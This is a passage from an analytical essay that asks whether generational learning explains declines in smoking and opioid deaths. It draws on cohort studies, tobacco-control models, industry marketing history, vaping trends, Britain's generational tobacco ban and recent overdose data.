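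But the same data suggest that publicizing a danger isn't enough to make young people act on it. Norwegians were most likely to start smoking at about 19. Those born in 1950 reached that age in 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report and almost twenty years after the first convincing studies, yet no cohort in the Norwegian study smoked more than they did. The estimates for 1950 are imprecise, with a range of 55% to 89% for women, and the study doesn't cover people born earlier.

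*Birth-cohort estimates of smoking initiation and prevalence in 20th century Australia* (Vaneckova, Wade and colleagues, 2021) pooled 33 surveys of 385,810 people born between 1910 and 1989. From the 1910s cohort to the 1960s cohort, smoking fell among men with each decade of birth, while a growing share of women took it up. At around age 40, the gap in smoking between men and women was as much as 30 percentage points for those born in the 1920s, 19 points for the 1930s, 14 for the 1940s and under 5 for the 1960s. The average age at which women smokers started fell from 26.6 for those born in the 1910s to 17.8 for those born in the 1960s.

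Australian women born in the 1960s turned 15 between 1975 and 1984, when the danger of smoking was publicly known. In Norway, women born between 1960 and 1975 were more likely than men of the same age to have smoked daily. In Britain, a third of the mothers of the 1958 birth cohort smoked in the fourth month of pregnancy, and 42% of the mothers of the 1970 cohort smoked in the ninth month.

One plausible explanation is that earlier women avoided smoking because it wasn't respectable for women, without knowing that it was harmful. When that norm weakened, women had little else to protect them. Tobacco companies then worked hard to associate smoking with emancipation. OSH, the US government's Office on Smoking and Health, describes how smoking uptake among girls aged 14 to 17 rose rapidly alongside sales of Virginia Slims, Silva Thins and Eve, three brands aimed at women. This correlation doesn't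 prove that the marketing caused the rise, but it is hard to think of anything the girls could have learned that would have made them start.

Defenders of generational learning can reply that women were at an earlier stage of the tobacco epidemic. On the usual account, men take up smoking first, women follow some years later, and smoking then falls in both groups. This eventually happened in Norway. But if each group has to go through the epidemic itself, women learned very little from the men's experience.

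### Starting younger

Some groups of teenagers became more likely to start smoking. *Trends in smoking initiation in Europe over 40 years* pools data on 119,104 people in 17 countries. Between 1970 and 2009, fewer people took up regular smoking at ages 16 to 20, although the decline levelled off in southern Europe after 1990. At ages 11 to 15, uptake rose markedly after 1990 in every region, except among boys in northern Europe.

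By around 2005, about 40 in every 1,000 western European children aged 11 to 15 who didn't yet smoke were starting each year. If that rate held at each age, about 18% would start over the five years (1 − 0.96⁵). In northern Europe, about 20 in 1,000 were starting each year at ages 16 to 20, or roughly 10% over five years.

The two trends may have the same cause. If the children most attracted to smoking begin at 14, fewer likely starters remain at 17, so uptake in the older group falls even if nobody has learned anything. This is the depletion problem again, except that people leave the group by starting to smoke rather than by dying. The figures also rely on adults' memories of childhood, and some of the earliest starters in the older cohorts will have died before anyone could interview them. That would make early smoking look rarer in the past than it was.

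Australian smokers show a similar pattern. Among women smokers, 8.4% of those born in the 1910s had started by age 15, compared with 28.8% of those born in the 1980s. But this share can rise even when fewer girls start young, if the number of smokers falls by a larger proportion. For example, if 40 in 100 women smoke and 10 of them started by 15, the share is 25%. If only 24 in 100 smoke in a later generation and 8 of them started by 15, the share is 33%.

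American surveys avoid the problem of memory by questioning teenagers directly. In Monitoring the Future, the share of high school seniors who had smoked in the past month rose from 28% in 1991 to more than 36% in 1997, although these students had grown up with warning labels on every packet. By 2024 the share had fallen below 3%. Cigarette prices rose sharply in the late 1990s and a large legal settlement restricted marketing, so a change in attitudes may not explain the whole fall. But the rise in the 1990s is hard to reconcile with the idea that once a society learns a lesson, it keeps it.

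### Never starting and giving up

A fall in adult smoking mixes two kinds of behaviour. Some people never start, and others start and give up. Holford and Levy, in *Supplemental Information About the Models*, set out how researchers reconstruct both from 36 American surveys conducted between 1965 and 2012. For each birth cohort, let *p* be the chance that someone who has never smoked starts at a given age, and *q* the chance that a smoker quits at a given age. Leaving deaths aside:

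- share who have ever smoked = 1 − the product of (1 − *p*) over all ages so far
- share of those smokers who still smoke = the product of (1 − *q*) over all ages so far
- share who smoke now = the first figure × the second

Suppose 60% of a cohort starts smoking, and 1% of the smokers quit each year. After 30 years, about 74% of them still smoke, which is 44% of the cohort. If only 30% of the cohort starts and the quit rate stays the same, 22% of the cohort still smokes after 30 years. If 60% starts but 5% of smokers quit each year, the figure is 13%. Adult smoking can therefore fall a lot even if new generations start smoking at the same rate as earlier ones.

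This matters because someone who smokes for 25 years, reads about lung cancer and gives up has certainly learned, but not in the generational sense. In Norway both things changed. Among early cohorts, the yearly chance of quitting crept up from about zero to 5% over 40 years of age. From the 1965 cohort onwards, it climbed from 5% to 15% in 20 years. (Some of these quitters only cut down to occasional smoking, which the study counts as giving up daily smoking.)

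People who learn of the danger after decades of smoking still benefit substantially from quitting. Among British doctors born around 1920, smoking from early adulthood tripled the death rate at a given age, and quitting at 50 halved the danger.

### How many deaths did tobacco control prevent?

In *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (2014), Yale biostatistician Theodore Holford and six colleagues estimated how many American lives tobacco control had saved. They reconstructed the smoking histories of Americans born in each year since 1864, then worked out how the same people would probably have smoked if tobacco control had never emerged, using one main scenario with a lower and an upper alternative. They applied separate death rates to smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked to calculate a death toll for the real history and for each scenario.

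Smoking killed about 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012. Without tobacco control, it would have killed an estimated 8.0 million more under the main scenario, and 7.4 million or 8.3 million more under the alternatives. Those who avoided an early death gained nearly 20 years of life on average.

The narrow range is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only the scenarios that Holford's team chose. Nobody can observe an America in which the 1964 report never appeared. *Development of the Counterfactual Smoking Histories* (Holford and Clark, 2012) describes the earlier work to estimate how the report's publication affected rates of starting and quitting and the number of cigarettes people smoked.

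A greater difficulty for the question of learning is that the imagined America lacks everything that followed the report, including changes in belief and custom as well as later taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free offices. Holford and Levy explain that the underlying model doesn't represent individual policies at all. The 8 million lives are a joint result of learning and law, and the method can't separate the two effects.

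In its first decade, tobacco control prevented 11% of the premature deaths that would otherwise have occurred, according to the University of Michigan. Between 2004 and 2012 it prevented 48%. Smokers and non-smokers die at fairly similar rates until after the age of 40, so almost everyone whose death tobacco control prevented before 1990 must have been born before 1950. They were at least 14 when the report came out in 1964, and many of them already smoked and later quit. For its first quarter-century, tobacco control probably succeeded in large part by getting existing users to stop.

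### What SimSmoke can and cannot show

David Levy, one of Holford's co-authors, developed SimSmoke, a model that starts from the policies. It tracks how many people have never smoked, smoke now or have quit. When a government raises tobacco taxes or bans smoking at work, the model changes the rates of starting and quitting by a set amount.

In the SimSmoke simulation of the United States, policies adopted since 1965 had cut smoking by more than half by 2014. Higher prices account for a reduction of about 24%, and so do the anti-smoking messages that stations had to air after regulators applied the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertising in 1967. The doctrine required broadcasters to present both sides of controversial issues. Smoke-free laws, treatment for smokers and spending on tobacco control programmes each account for a reduction of between 3% and 5.5%.

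The effect of each policy is an input to the model, so these figures don't establish what caused the decline. Holford and Levy say that the assumed effects come from published research and expert judgement. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, which describes a version that also covers smokeless tobacco, lists some of them: a 10% rise in price reduces smoking by 4% among people aged 10 to 17, 3% at 18 to 24, 2% at 25 to 34 and 1% at 35 to 64. The large fall in smoking that the model attributes to higher prices follows from these assumptions.

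SimSmoke's inputs are reasonable, and it reproduces the trend in American smoking fairly well. But other combinations of effects could produce the same trend, including one in which taxes had a smaller effect and changing attitudes a larger one. If DeCicca and colleagues were right about anti-smoking sentiment, a model that uses price effects from studies that don't account for it will attribute to taxes some of the decline that beliefs caused.

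The Fairness Doctrine also shows that policy and learning are hard to separate. Regulators compelled stations to broadcast anti-smoking messages, which, if they worked, did so by changing what viewers believed. Under SimSmoke's assumptions, this brief policy is projected to avert more deaths by 2065 than any other American tobacco policy, with 10.4 million averted compared with 7.3 million for price increases.

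SimSmoke gives about 2 million deaths averted by 2014, while Holford's team gives 8 million by 2012. The difference of 6 million can't simply be attributed to learning, even though SimSmoke counts only policies, because the models differ in other ways. SimSmoke ignores how much people smoke and how smoking varies by birth cohort. Its comparison scenario also keeps the policies and smoking habits of the mid-1960s, when people had already been reading about cancer for a decade. The gap is better evidence of how much these estimates depend on the comparison scenario than of how much people learned.

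### Who managed to quit?

If knowledge drove the decline, people with more education should have responded first, and they did. In the mid-1960s, American college graduates smoked almost as much as adults who hadn't finished high school. In 2021, according to the CDC, about 3% of adults with a graduate degree smoked, compared with about 31% of those whose highest qualification was the GED, a high school equivalency certificate. Hall and Doran also note large differences by income, race and region.

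A better understanding of the evidence may not explain why more educated people smoked less. In *Schooling and Health* (1982), the economists Phillip Farrell and Victor Fuchs found that the difference in smoking between more and less educated people at age 24 was already there at 17, when they had all had the same amount of schooling. The extra years of education therefore can't have caused it. Something else, such as family background or a greater concern for the future, may lead people both to stay in school and to avoid cigarettes.

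The pattern is similar for quitting. Daniel Kotz and Robert West reported in *Explaining the social gradient in smoking cessation* (2009) that poorer English smokers were about as likely as richer ones to try to quit, but less likely to succeed. Poorer smokers evidently knew they had a reason to stop. They tended to be more dependent on nicotine, and quitting is harder for someone who lives among smokers or is under constant stress. According to the UK government, three-quarters of British smokers say they wish they had never started, so they are unlikely to need more warnings about lung cancer.

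The averages therefore hide rather unequal protection. A doctor's children and a cleaner's children may know the dangers of smoking equally well, but the cleaner's children are more likely to have parents and friends who smoke, and so more likely to become smokers themselves. Nearly everyone in a society can know about a danger while the harm becomes concentrated among the people least able to act on that knowledge.

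### What the industry did with the lesson

Cigarette manufacturers tried to stop people from learning that smoking was harmful. In January 1954, the main American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It disputed the evidence linking smoking to cancer and promised to fund research. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy with the words "doubt is our product." Believing that scientists still disagreed gave smokers enough reason to put off quitting, even if they weren't convinced that cigarettes were safe.

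Filters were a cleverer response because they gave frightened smokers something to do about the danger. Filtered cigarettes made up less than 1% of American sales in 1950 and about half by 1960. "Light" cigarettes followed, many with tiny holes in the filter that let in air, so that testing machines measured less tar. But smokers drew harder, took more puffs or covered the holes with their fingers, and got much of the nicotine and tar they were used to. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that these design changes had not meaningfully benefited public health.

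Some evidence favours the newer cigarettes. Among British men aged 35 to 54, lung cancer deaths fell faster than smoking did between 1950 and 1990, which suggests that the risk to those who kept smoking had dropped somewhat. But the US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had increased the risk of adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer.

A smoker who switched to a light brand in 1975 had learned that tar was dangerous and was acting on that knowledge. The lesson was true, but the company used it to keep a customer who might otherwise have quit. This is a serious problem for the idea that societies develop antibodies, as Graham says they did to cigarettes. Unlike an infection, a tobacco company can study how people try to protect themselves and adapt its marketing. Individual smokers also had no practical way to discover that they were being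 misled. Internal documents and laboratory work helped expose the deception, and in 2006 a federal court ruled that the companies had misled the public and ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". Congress banned the terms in 2009.

### Did the lesson carry over to vapes and pouches?

By the late 2010s, American teenagers had largely given up cigarettes, so vapes were a good test of what they had learned. Vapes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that users inhale. In the Monitoring the Future survey, the share of high school seniors who had vaped nicotine in the past year rose from 19% in 2017 to 35% in 2020, then fell to 21% by 2024.

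The rise in vaping suggests that many teenagers had learned to avoid cigarettes but not nicotine. They strongly disapproved of cigarettes as smelly, deadly and old-fashioned, but that description didn't fit e-cigarettes, which came in fruit flavours and looked like USB sticks.

Teenagers who vape instead of smoking very probably reduce their risk, because most of the harm from cigarettes comes from the smoke and vapes burn no tobacco, although the effects of vaping for forty years are not yet known. A defender of generational learning could therefore argue that teenagers who vaped had understood the lesson about smoking. But switching from cigarettes can explain only part of the rise in vaping. About a quarter of high school seniors had vaped nicotine in the past month in 2019, while only about a tenth had smoked in the past month in 2017, before vaping took off. Many of the vapers were therefore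 new nicotine users who would not otherwise have smoked.

The fall in vaping after 2020 is more encouraging. Vaping dropped by 40% in four years, whereas cigarette smoking took decades to fall that far. Teenagers could see that a classmate who had to leave lessons to vape was addicted, and people learn easily about harms that are so quick and visible. But at the end of 2019 the United States raised the minimum age for buying tobacco and vapes to 21. Regulators restricted many flavoured cartridges a few weeks later, and the pandemic then closed the schools where teenagers had shared their vapes. Each of these changes would have reduced vaping even if no one had changed their mind about it.

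A newer product is the nicotine pouch, a small bag, usually without tobacco leaf, that people hold between the lip and gum. The share of American high school seniors who had used pouches in the past year rose from about 3% in 2023 to 6% in 2024. That share is still small, but a student could come to distrust vapes and still see nothing wrong with pouches.

European evidence also points to substitution. In Norway, the use of snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, has increased markedly since about 2000. Di Silvestre and colleagues think it may have contributed to the sharp fall in smoking among people born after 1980, although they consider its causal effect uncertain. Snus is much less dangerous than cigarettes, so Norwegians may well be healthier for the change. But in a survey about smoking alone, snus users who had never smoked would look like people who had learned to refuse tobacco.

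*Trends in initiation of regular cigarette smoking in 28 European countries, 1940–2019* reports that adult smoking across the European Union fell from 39.4% in 2002 to 24% in 2023. It also cites data suggesting that young people are taking up nicotine and tobacco products earlier, and at higher rates, than previous generations did. In Britain, where smoking is at its lowest level in modern times, a fifth of children aged 11 to 17 have used e-cigarettes, according to the University of Bath. These children can't have learned a general wariness of nicotine from their grandparents' experience, though having tried an e-cigarette doesn't mean they are addicted.

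### Why Britain did not wait

The British ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the oldest of them turn 18. Adults who buy it for them will also commit an offence, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*.

Legislators seem to have thought carefully about substitution between tobacco products. The ban covers hand-rolling tobacco, cigars, pipe tobacco and waterpipes as well as cigarettes, according to the WHO's *The Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, so young people who can't buy cigarettes can't legally turn to hookah instead. Vapes and pouches remain legal for adults, partly because vapes help smokers to quit. The country has added nicotine products to its age limit one type at a time, and ministers extended the ban on sales to under-18s to all vapes and nicotine products only on 29 October 2026 (Department of Health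 and Social Care, *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes*, 2026), 76 years after Doll and Hill's first study.

Fewer than one adult in ten smokes, so if learning had worked and was still working, the government could have let the habit die out without such a law. The UK government's *Modelling for the smokefree generation policy* partly explains why it legislated anyway. The government accepts that the decline could be expected to continue, but considers it plausible that without action smoking could stall or even rise, as it had in Australia and New York. The model's baseline holds the rates of starting, quitting and relapse at their 2023 values. Smoking then falls below today's level but eventually stops falling, because some young people keep starting.

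On these assumptions, learning greatly reduces smoking but doesn't end it. Britain still has 5.3 million smokers, and smoking kills about 80,000 people a year in the UK. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, argued that cigarettes "take choice away by addicting people". If Whitty is right, even a well-informed population needs more than information, because a 15-year-old who knows the risks but smokes for a few months may no longer be free to stop.

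Critics can reasonably object that the law will treat two adults born a day apart differently for the rest of their lives, and that it may push some buyers towards illegal sellers. Someone who expects smoking to keep falling can also argue that the law will be credited with a decline that would have happened anyway. These objections don't make relying on learning alone seem any safer, since no country has eliminated smoking that way.

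The law does depend on learning in another way. Parliament could hardly have passed it in 1950, when most men smoked. It became politically possible after smokers had become a small minority, most of whom regretted starting. This supports Graham's view that customs change before laws do. It also means that the law came too late for the generations who needed it most, those who took up cigarettes when smoking was the norm.

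Laws can also disappear faster than customs. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2022, for people born from the same date, and a new government repealed it in early 2024 before it had stopped any sales. New Zealanders could still rely on what they knew about smoking. A repeal in Britain in 2060 would be riskier, because nobody under 52 would ever have been able to buy cigarettes legally, and many of them might never have watched a smoker die. They would know that their grandparents' generation had considered cigarettes dangerous, much as American teenagers in the 1990s knew that an older generation had considered LSD dangerous.

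## Why did opioid epidemics return after earlier generations had learned from them?

By about 1900, American doctors had learned that they were addicting their patients to morphine, and many had begun to prescribe it more carefully. A century later, doctors helped start a far deadlier epidemic with a similar drug. The history of opioids, which include opium, morphine, heroin, oxycodone and fentanyl, is therefore a test of whether a lesson lasts after the people who learned it have died. The history of cigarettes can't yet provide that test.

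### How the first epidemic ended

Nineteenth-century Americans took opium-based medicines much as people now take aspirin. The average citizen did not see opium as dangerous until late in the century, according to Chestnut Health Systems' *Patent Medicine and Addiction in America*. The hypodermic syringe let doctors relieve almost any complaint within minutes, and Courtwright compares it to a magic wand in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Inside Story of America's 19th-Century Opiate Addiction*. By 1895 about 1 in 200 Americans was addicted, and the typical addict was a white woman of the middle or upper class. Courtwright's *The Hidden Epidemic* begins with a fictional addict, Mrs Dubose in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose doctor had given her morphine for pain many years before.

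In *Dark Paradise*, his history of American opiate addiction, Courtwright estimates that the addiction rate peaked in the 1890s and then declined. The decline began before Congress passed the main federal law, the Harrison Act of December 1914, which made sellers and prescribers of opiates register and pay a tax. That timing is one sign of learning, but some states already required a prescription before 1914, and from 1906 a federal act made the makers of patent medicines list opiates on the label.

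Courtwright gives younger doctors some of the credit. In a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Advertising Shaped the First Opioid Epidemic*, he writes that by 1900 doctors fresh from their training were addicting fewer patients than colleagues who had qualified around the middle of the century. In 1889, the Boston physician James Adams estimated that there were about 150,000 "medical addicts", and doctors like him urged their colleagues to use newer, non-opiate painkillers.

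We can't measure the younger doctors' share of the decline, because there are no good records of prescriptions by doctors' age, but arithmetic suggests a limit. If doctors practised for 40 years, new ones would have replaced about half of the profession in the 20 years before the Harrison Act. If the new doctors addicted nobody and the older ones never changed their habits, the number of new medical addicts each year would have fallen by about half. The real effect of replacement was probably smaller, since new doctors did addict some patients. Older doctors who changed their minds must have contributed too, as did changes unrelated to addiction. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and cleaner water reduced the bowel diseases that doctors had treated with opium.

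In this unusual form of generational learning, a patient born in 1880 was safer than one born in 1840 mainly because her doctor knew more, even if she knew no more herself. This made the lesson much easier to teach, because a little over 100,000 doctors had to change their habits rather than 76 million people. It also meant that anyone who later wanted to undo the lesson only had to persuade doctors.

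The decline in medical addiction did not end opiate addiction either. Bayer began selling heroin as a cough remedy in 1898. Within about fifteen years, young men in the cities were taking it for pleasure, and their doctors' caution did nothing to protect them.

### A lesson that went too far

Doctors who trained after 1914 had another reason to be careful, because federal agents prosecuted some doctors who supplied addicts. By the middle of the century, many gave too little morphine even to patients in severe pain. In 1973 the psychiatrists Richard Marks and Edward Sachar reported that most of the hospital patients they studied were still in moderate or severe distress despite receiving opioids, partly because their doctors overestimated the danger of addiction. *Opioids' Long Shadow* (Meldrum, 2020) treats the change in attitudes to pain between the 1950s and the 1970s as one of three episodes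 in which the need to relieve pain conflicted with the need to prevent addiction.

The reformers of the 1980s had a good case, at least for treating the dying, because a rule that protected people with headaches in 1900 was cruel to people with terminal cancer in 1970. In 1986 the World Health Organization published guidelines that supported opioids for cancer pain. Some specialists went further and proposed them for long-lasting pain from other causes, on much weaker evidence. One influential paper, by Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, described 38 patients. In the mid-1990s the American Pain Society campaigned for doctors to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", checked as routinely as pulse and temperature, and new hospital standards followed in 2001.

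Supporters of wider prescribing often cited a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one dose of a narcotic, they found only four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. The finding may well have been correct, but hospital staff controlled the doses and the letter did not cover what happened after patients went home. Doctors could therefore learn nothing from it about prescribing opioids for months to someone with a bad back.

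In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Pamela Leung and colleagues tracked how later authors used the letter. They found that 608 papers had cited it, while a typical letter from the same period had 11 citations. Of those papers, 72% cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients who took opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Some authors had probably taken the claim from one another without reading the original, as copiers do in Rogers's model when they copy other copiers.

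Citations increased considerably after Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in the mid-1990s. Art Van Zee describes the sales campaign in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009). Purdue trained its sales representatives to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was less than 1%, and more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses attended its conferences on pain. OxyContin sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2007 a Purdue company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misbranding the drug.

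### Did doctors forget, or did someone persuade them?

Doctors still knew that opioids were addictive, even though none who qualified in 1985 had treated a morphine addict of the 1890s. The reformers knew this and argued openly against the old caution, which some of them called "opiophobia", and Purdue paid to spread the argument. Doctors therefore heard from people they trusted that what they had learned was out of date. This differs from generational forgetting, in which a lesson is lost because nobody passes it on, as with teenagers who have never heard of LSD.

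If forgetting were responsible, prescribing should have risen gradually in every state as older doctors retired, whereas persuasion should have made it jump among doctors of all ages, most of all where the sales effort was greatest.

In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), Abby Alpert, William Evans and colleagues tested the effect of OxyContin's marketing by comparing states. When the drug came out in 1996, five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms, with one copy for the state. Purdue's internal documents show that the company considered the forms a serious obstacle and suggest that it marketed less in those states. Pharmacies there received about half as much OxyContin per person in the following years. Overdose death rates in the five states were higher than in the rest of the country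 before 1996 but lower soon afterwards, and they grew more slowly for the next twenty years.

The 1890s were as distant for doctors in Texas as for doctors in Ohio, so forgetting alone can't explain that difference. The forms may also have directly discouraged prescribing, so it's hard to say how much of the gap came from less marketing and how much from more paperwork. Either way, an administrative rule seems to have protected people better than doctors' collective memory did.

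Forgetting probably still mattered, because it made doctors easier to persuade. A doctor in 1905 who heard a salesman claim that morphine rarely caused addiction would have met people who were addicted to it. In 1996, few family doctors had enough experience of long-term opioid treatment to contradict such a claim.

International figures also count against the idea that such lessons simply fade with time, because death rates in two regions moved in opposite directions over the same period. *Global and regional burdens of opioid use disorder from 1990 to 2021* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 1990 and 2021, deaths from opioid use disorder rose from 1.4 to 14.5 per 100,000 people in high-income North America and fell from 1.7 to 0.3 in East Asia. The regions differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause.

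### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

Researchers usually divide the American epidemic into waves. The first began in the late 1990s with prescription opioids. Heroin deaths began to climb steeply around 2010, followed around 2013 by deaths from illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. Forensic's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Dropped in 2024, But Progress is Uneven* adds a fourth wave, in which people die from fentanyl combined with stimulants such as cocaine.

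Doctors eventually relearned their lesson. Opioid prescriptions per person peaked in 2012 and had fallen by almost half by 2020, partly because of new guidelines, lawsuits and state monitoring. But this came too late for people who were already dependent. In 2010 Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject, and many who had misused it switched to heroin, which was cheap and easy to find. Heroin killed about 3,000 Americans in 2010 and more than 15,000 in 2017.

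Heroin had an especially bad reputation, but many people came to it through prescription opioids. In *The Changing Face of Heroin Use in the United States* (2014), Theodore Cicero and colleagues asked people in treatment which opioid they had used first. More than 80% of those who had begun in the 1960s had started with heroin, while 75% of those who had begun in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid. Many in the later group may have known that heroin was dangerous, but they had begun with something that looked like medicine and were already addicted by the time they faced a choice about heroin. This fits Johnston's remark, quoted by Clark, that young people's beliefs about drugs "tend to be drug-specific."

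With fentanyl, many users had no choice to make. Dealers mixed it into heroin and pressed it into counterfeit pills, and people who bought methamphetamine sometimes took it without knowing. Fentanyl deaths rose more than 25-fold over 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023, according to Vangelov and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*

The epidemic looks even less like a series of lessons when all drugs are counted together. Donald Burke, Hawre Jalal and their co-authors found that the overdose death rate had grown exponentially since at least the late 1970s. The Cato Institute's *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* describes this result as remarkably stable. Deaths from particular drugs rose and fell while the total kept climbing, so Americans may have learned to avoid one drug after another without becoming any safer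 overall.

### Which cohorts fared worst?

In the age-period-cohort study *Increasing Prescription Opioid and Heroin Overdose Mortality in the United States, 1999–2014*, Huang, Keyes and Li (2018) compared each cohort's risk of dying from an overdose with that of people born in 1977 and 1978. Baby boomers born between 1947 and 1964 had a higher risk for both prescription opioids and heroin. The risk was about 27% higher for prescription opioids among those born in 1955–56, and about 32% higher for heroin among those born in 1953–54. People born between 1979 and 1992 had a higher risk for heroin only, by about 23% for those born in 1989–90.

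In *Age and generational patterns of overdose death risk from opioids and other drugs*, Jalal and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in later data. Baby boomers again had an unusually high risk of overdose death, as did adults born around the 1980s, whose deaths mostly involved heroin and fentanyl.

The baby boomers are a difficult case for the idea that seeing a drug's harm protects people. They were teenagers and young adults during the heroin epidemic of the late 1960s and early 1970s, so they saw it more closely than any later cohort. But many of them also tried drugs in those years, and some never stopped. An epidemic leaves a cohort with both memories of the harm and addicted members, and the addiction may affect its death rate more than the memories do. Boomers were also reaching the age when back and joint pain become common just as doctors began prescribing opioids more freely.

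The later cohorts fit generational forgetting somewhat better. People born in the late 1970s had a lower risk than those born just before or after them. Heroin deaths then rose among the younger cohorts, which could mean that fewer of them knew heroin's dangers. It could equally mean that they reached the age of experimenting with drugs when many homes had prescription opioids in them. In any age-period-cohort study, rises and falls like these are more reliable evidence than a steady trend from one cohort to the next.

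That caution applies to *Trend analysis and future projections of global burden of opioid use disorder* (2025), in which Jiang, Zhao and Zhu report a declining risk in later birth cohorts worldwide. They used the intrinsic estimator, which they say gives unique and unbiased estimates of all three effects. Bell warns against this kind of claim. The global result also provides little evidence about the United States.

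*America's Opioid Crisis*, an analysis of CDC death records, reports that the opioid death rate among Americans aged 18 to 25 fell from 13.3 per 100,000 in 2019 to 9.3 in 2024, the steepest fall of any age group. Americans born around 2002 were therefore dying from opioids less often than those born around 1997 did at the same age. It is unclear whether they had learned something, because the reasons for the wider fall in overdose deaths are disputed.

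### Why have deaths fallen since 2023?

Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024 (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*). In August 2026, the CDC predicted a total of 67,798 for the 12 months to March, 12.3% lower than a year before. The total for the 12 months to April was an estimated 66,937, down about 40% from the peak in the summer of 2023 (Dasgupta, 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). But deaths rose in 430 counties in the latest year (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*), and the death rate is still almost 18 times its 1979 level.

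A shortage of fentanyl is probably the best single explanation. Vangelov and colleagues combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit posts and concluded that the illegal fentanyl trade had suffered a major disruption. Posts about a "drought" on the site's fentanyl forum became 10 to 15 times as common in 2023, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. Peter Reuter, one of the team, also points out that prices should have fallen if many customers had given up the drug, but they didn't. That argument is good but not decisive, because prices can also hold steady if supply and demand shrink together.

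Greg Midgette and Reuter, writing for Brookings, add that drug deaths that don't involve fentanyl have stayed around 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. If Americans had become warier of drugs in general, those deaths should have fallen too.

The shortage can't fully explain the fall in deaths, because death rates had already peaked in much of the country when it began. Dasgupta's figures show that 25 states reached their peak in 2020 or 2021 and another 20 before the middle of 2023. Critics also doubt that China had acted effectively against the makers of fentanyl's ingredients by then. The Cato Institute argues that the fall came instead from safer patterns of drug use, naloxone and adaptation to a more dangerous market. Experts told PBS that the pandemic may have caused some of the earlier rise, because treatment was hard to get and people were more likely to overdose alone.

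Recent evidence weakens the case that naloxone helped reduce overdose deaths. In Drug Policy Alliance's *Overdose Deaths are Declining* (2025), Dasgupta called its wider distribution very likely one of the key drivers of the decline. But Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) describes a study of 2.5 million nonfatal overdoses in ambulance records. After May 2023, opioid overdoses were 32.7% below the level expected from earlier trends, while ambulance crews and bystanders gave naloxone at almost the same rate per overdose as before. Use by bystanders was 28.6% lower than expected.

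Ambulance records, though, miss overdoses that a friend reverses with naloxone when nobody calls 911, so those overdoses seem not to have happened. Midgette and Reuter's comparison with Canada avoids this problem. Canada made naloxone available without a prescription in 2016, seven years before the United States, and its deaths fell at about the same time as American ones.

Treatment doesn't explain much either. In 2023 Congress stopped requiring doctors to have a special licence to prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. The monthly number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients barely changed.

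Deaths among those most at risk could matter more. Fentanyl killed 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023. A government survey estimated that 816,000 Americans used it in 2023. At around 70,000 deaths a year, that would mean more than 8% of users were dying annually. Midgette and Reuter think the survey missed most users, since many didn't know they were taking fentanyl. If there were 4 million users, the same number of deaths would be less than 2%. The true number of users is unknown, so nobody can say how much these deaths have reduced the population at risk. They can produce a lasting fall only if fewer new users replace those who die, which depends partly on how many young people start using.

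Fewer young people do seem to be starting to misuse opioids. In Monitoring the Future, the share of high school seniors who had misused prescription opioids in the past year fell from more than 9% in 2004 to about 1% in 2023. This could be learning, but doctors were also prescribing far fewer pills, and Monitoring the Future attributed the fall in tranquilizer use in the 1980s to a similar drop in prescribing. Deaths didn't fall with use at first, because counterfeit pills had made experimenting with drugs more dangerous. Joseph Friedman and colleagues found that overdose deaths among 14- to 18-year-olds nearly doubled between 2019 and 2020, from 492 to 954, although teenage drug use wasn't rising.

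Existing users have learned some things. In one study that Midgette and Reuter cite, 46 of 52 people who had recently experienced or witnessed an overdose reversal said they had used less, changed how they took the drug or abstained after xylazine, a veterinary sedative, appeared in the supply. Xylazine causes terrible wounds, so users could see the harm quickly. But users don't always adapt fast enough to keep deaths from rising. Fentanyl was already a serious problem in New York City by 2019, when 1,497 people died of overdoses there, and in 2022 overdoses killed 3,026.

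### Evidence that would single out learning

A supply shortage should affect users of every age, whereas generational learning should mainly reduce the number of young people who start using opioids, so the figures for ages 18 to 25 are encouraging. KFF also reports that in the second half of 2023 opioid deaths fell in every age group except people over 65, most of whom were baby boomers. But young people are more likely than older people to take pills from friends, so changes in the pill supply could produce the same pattern.

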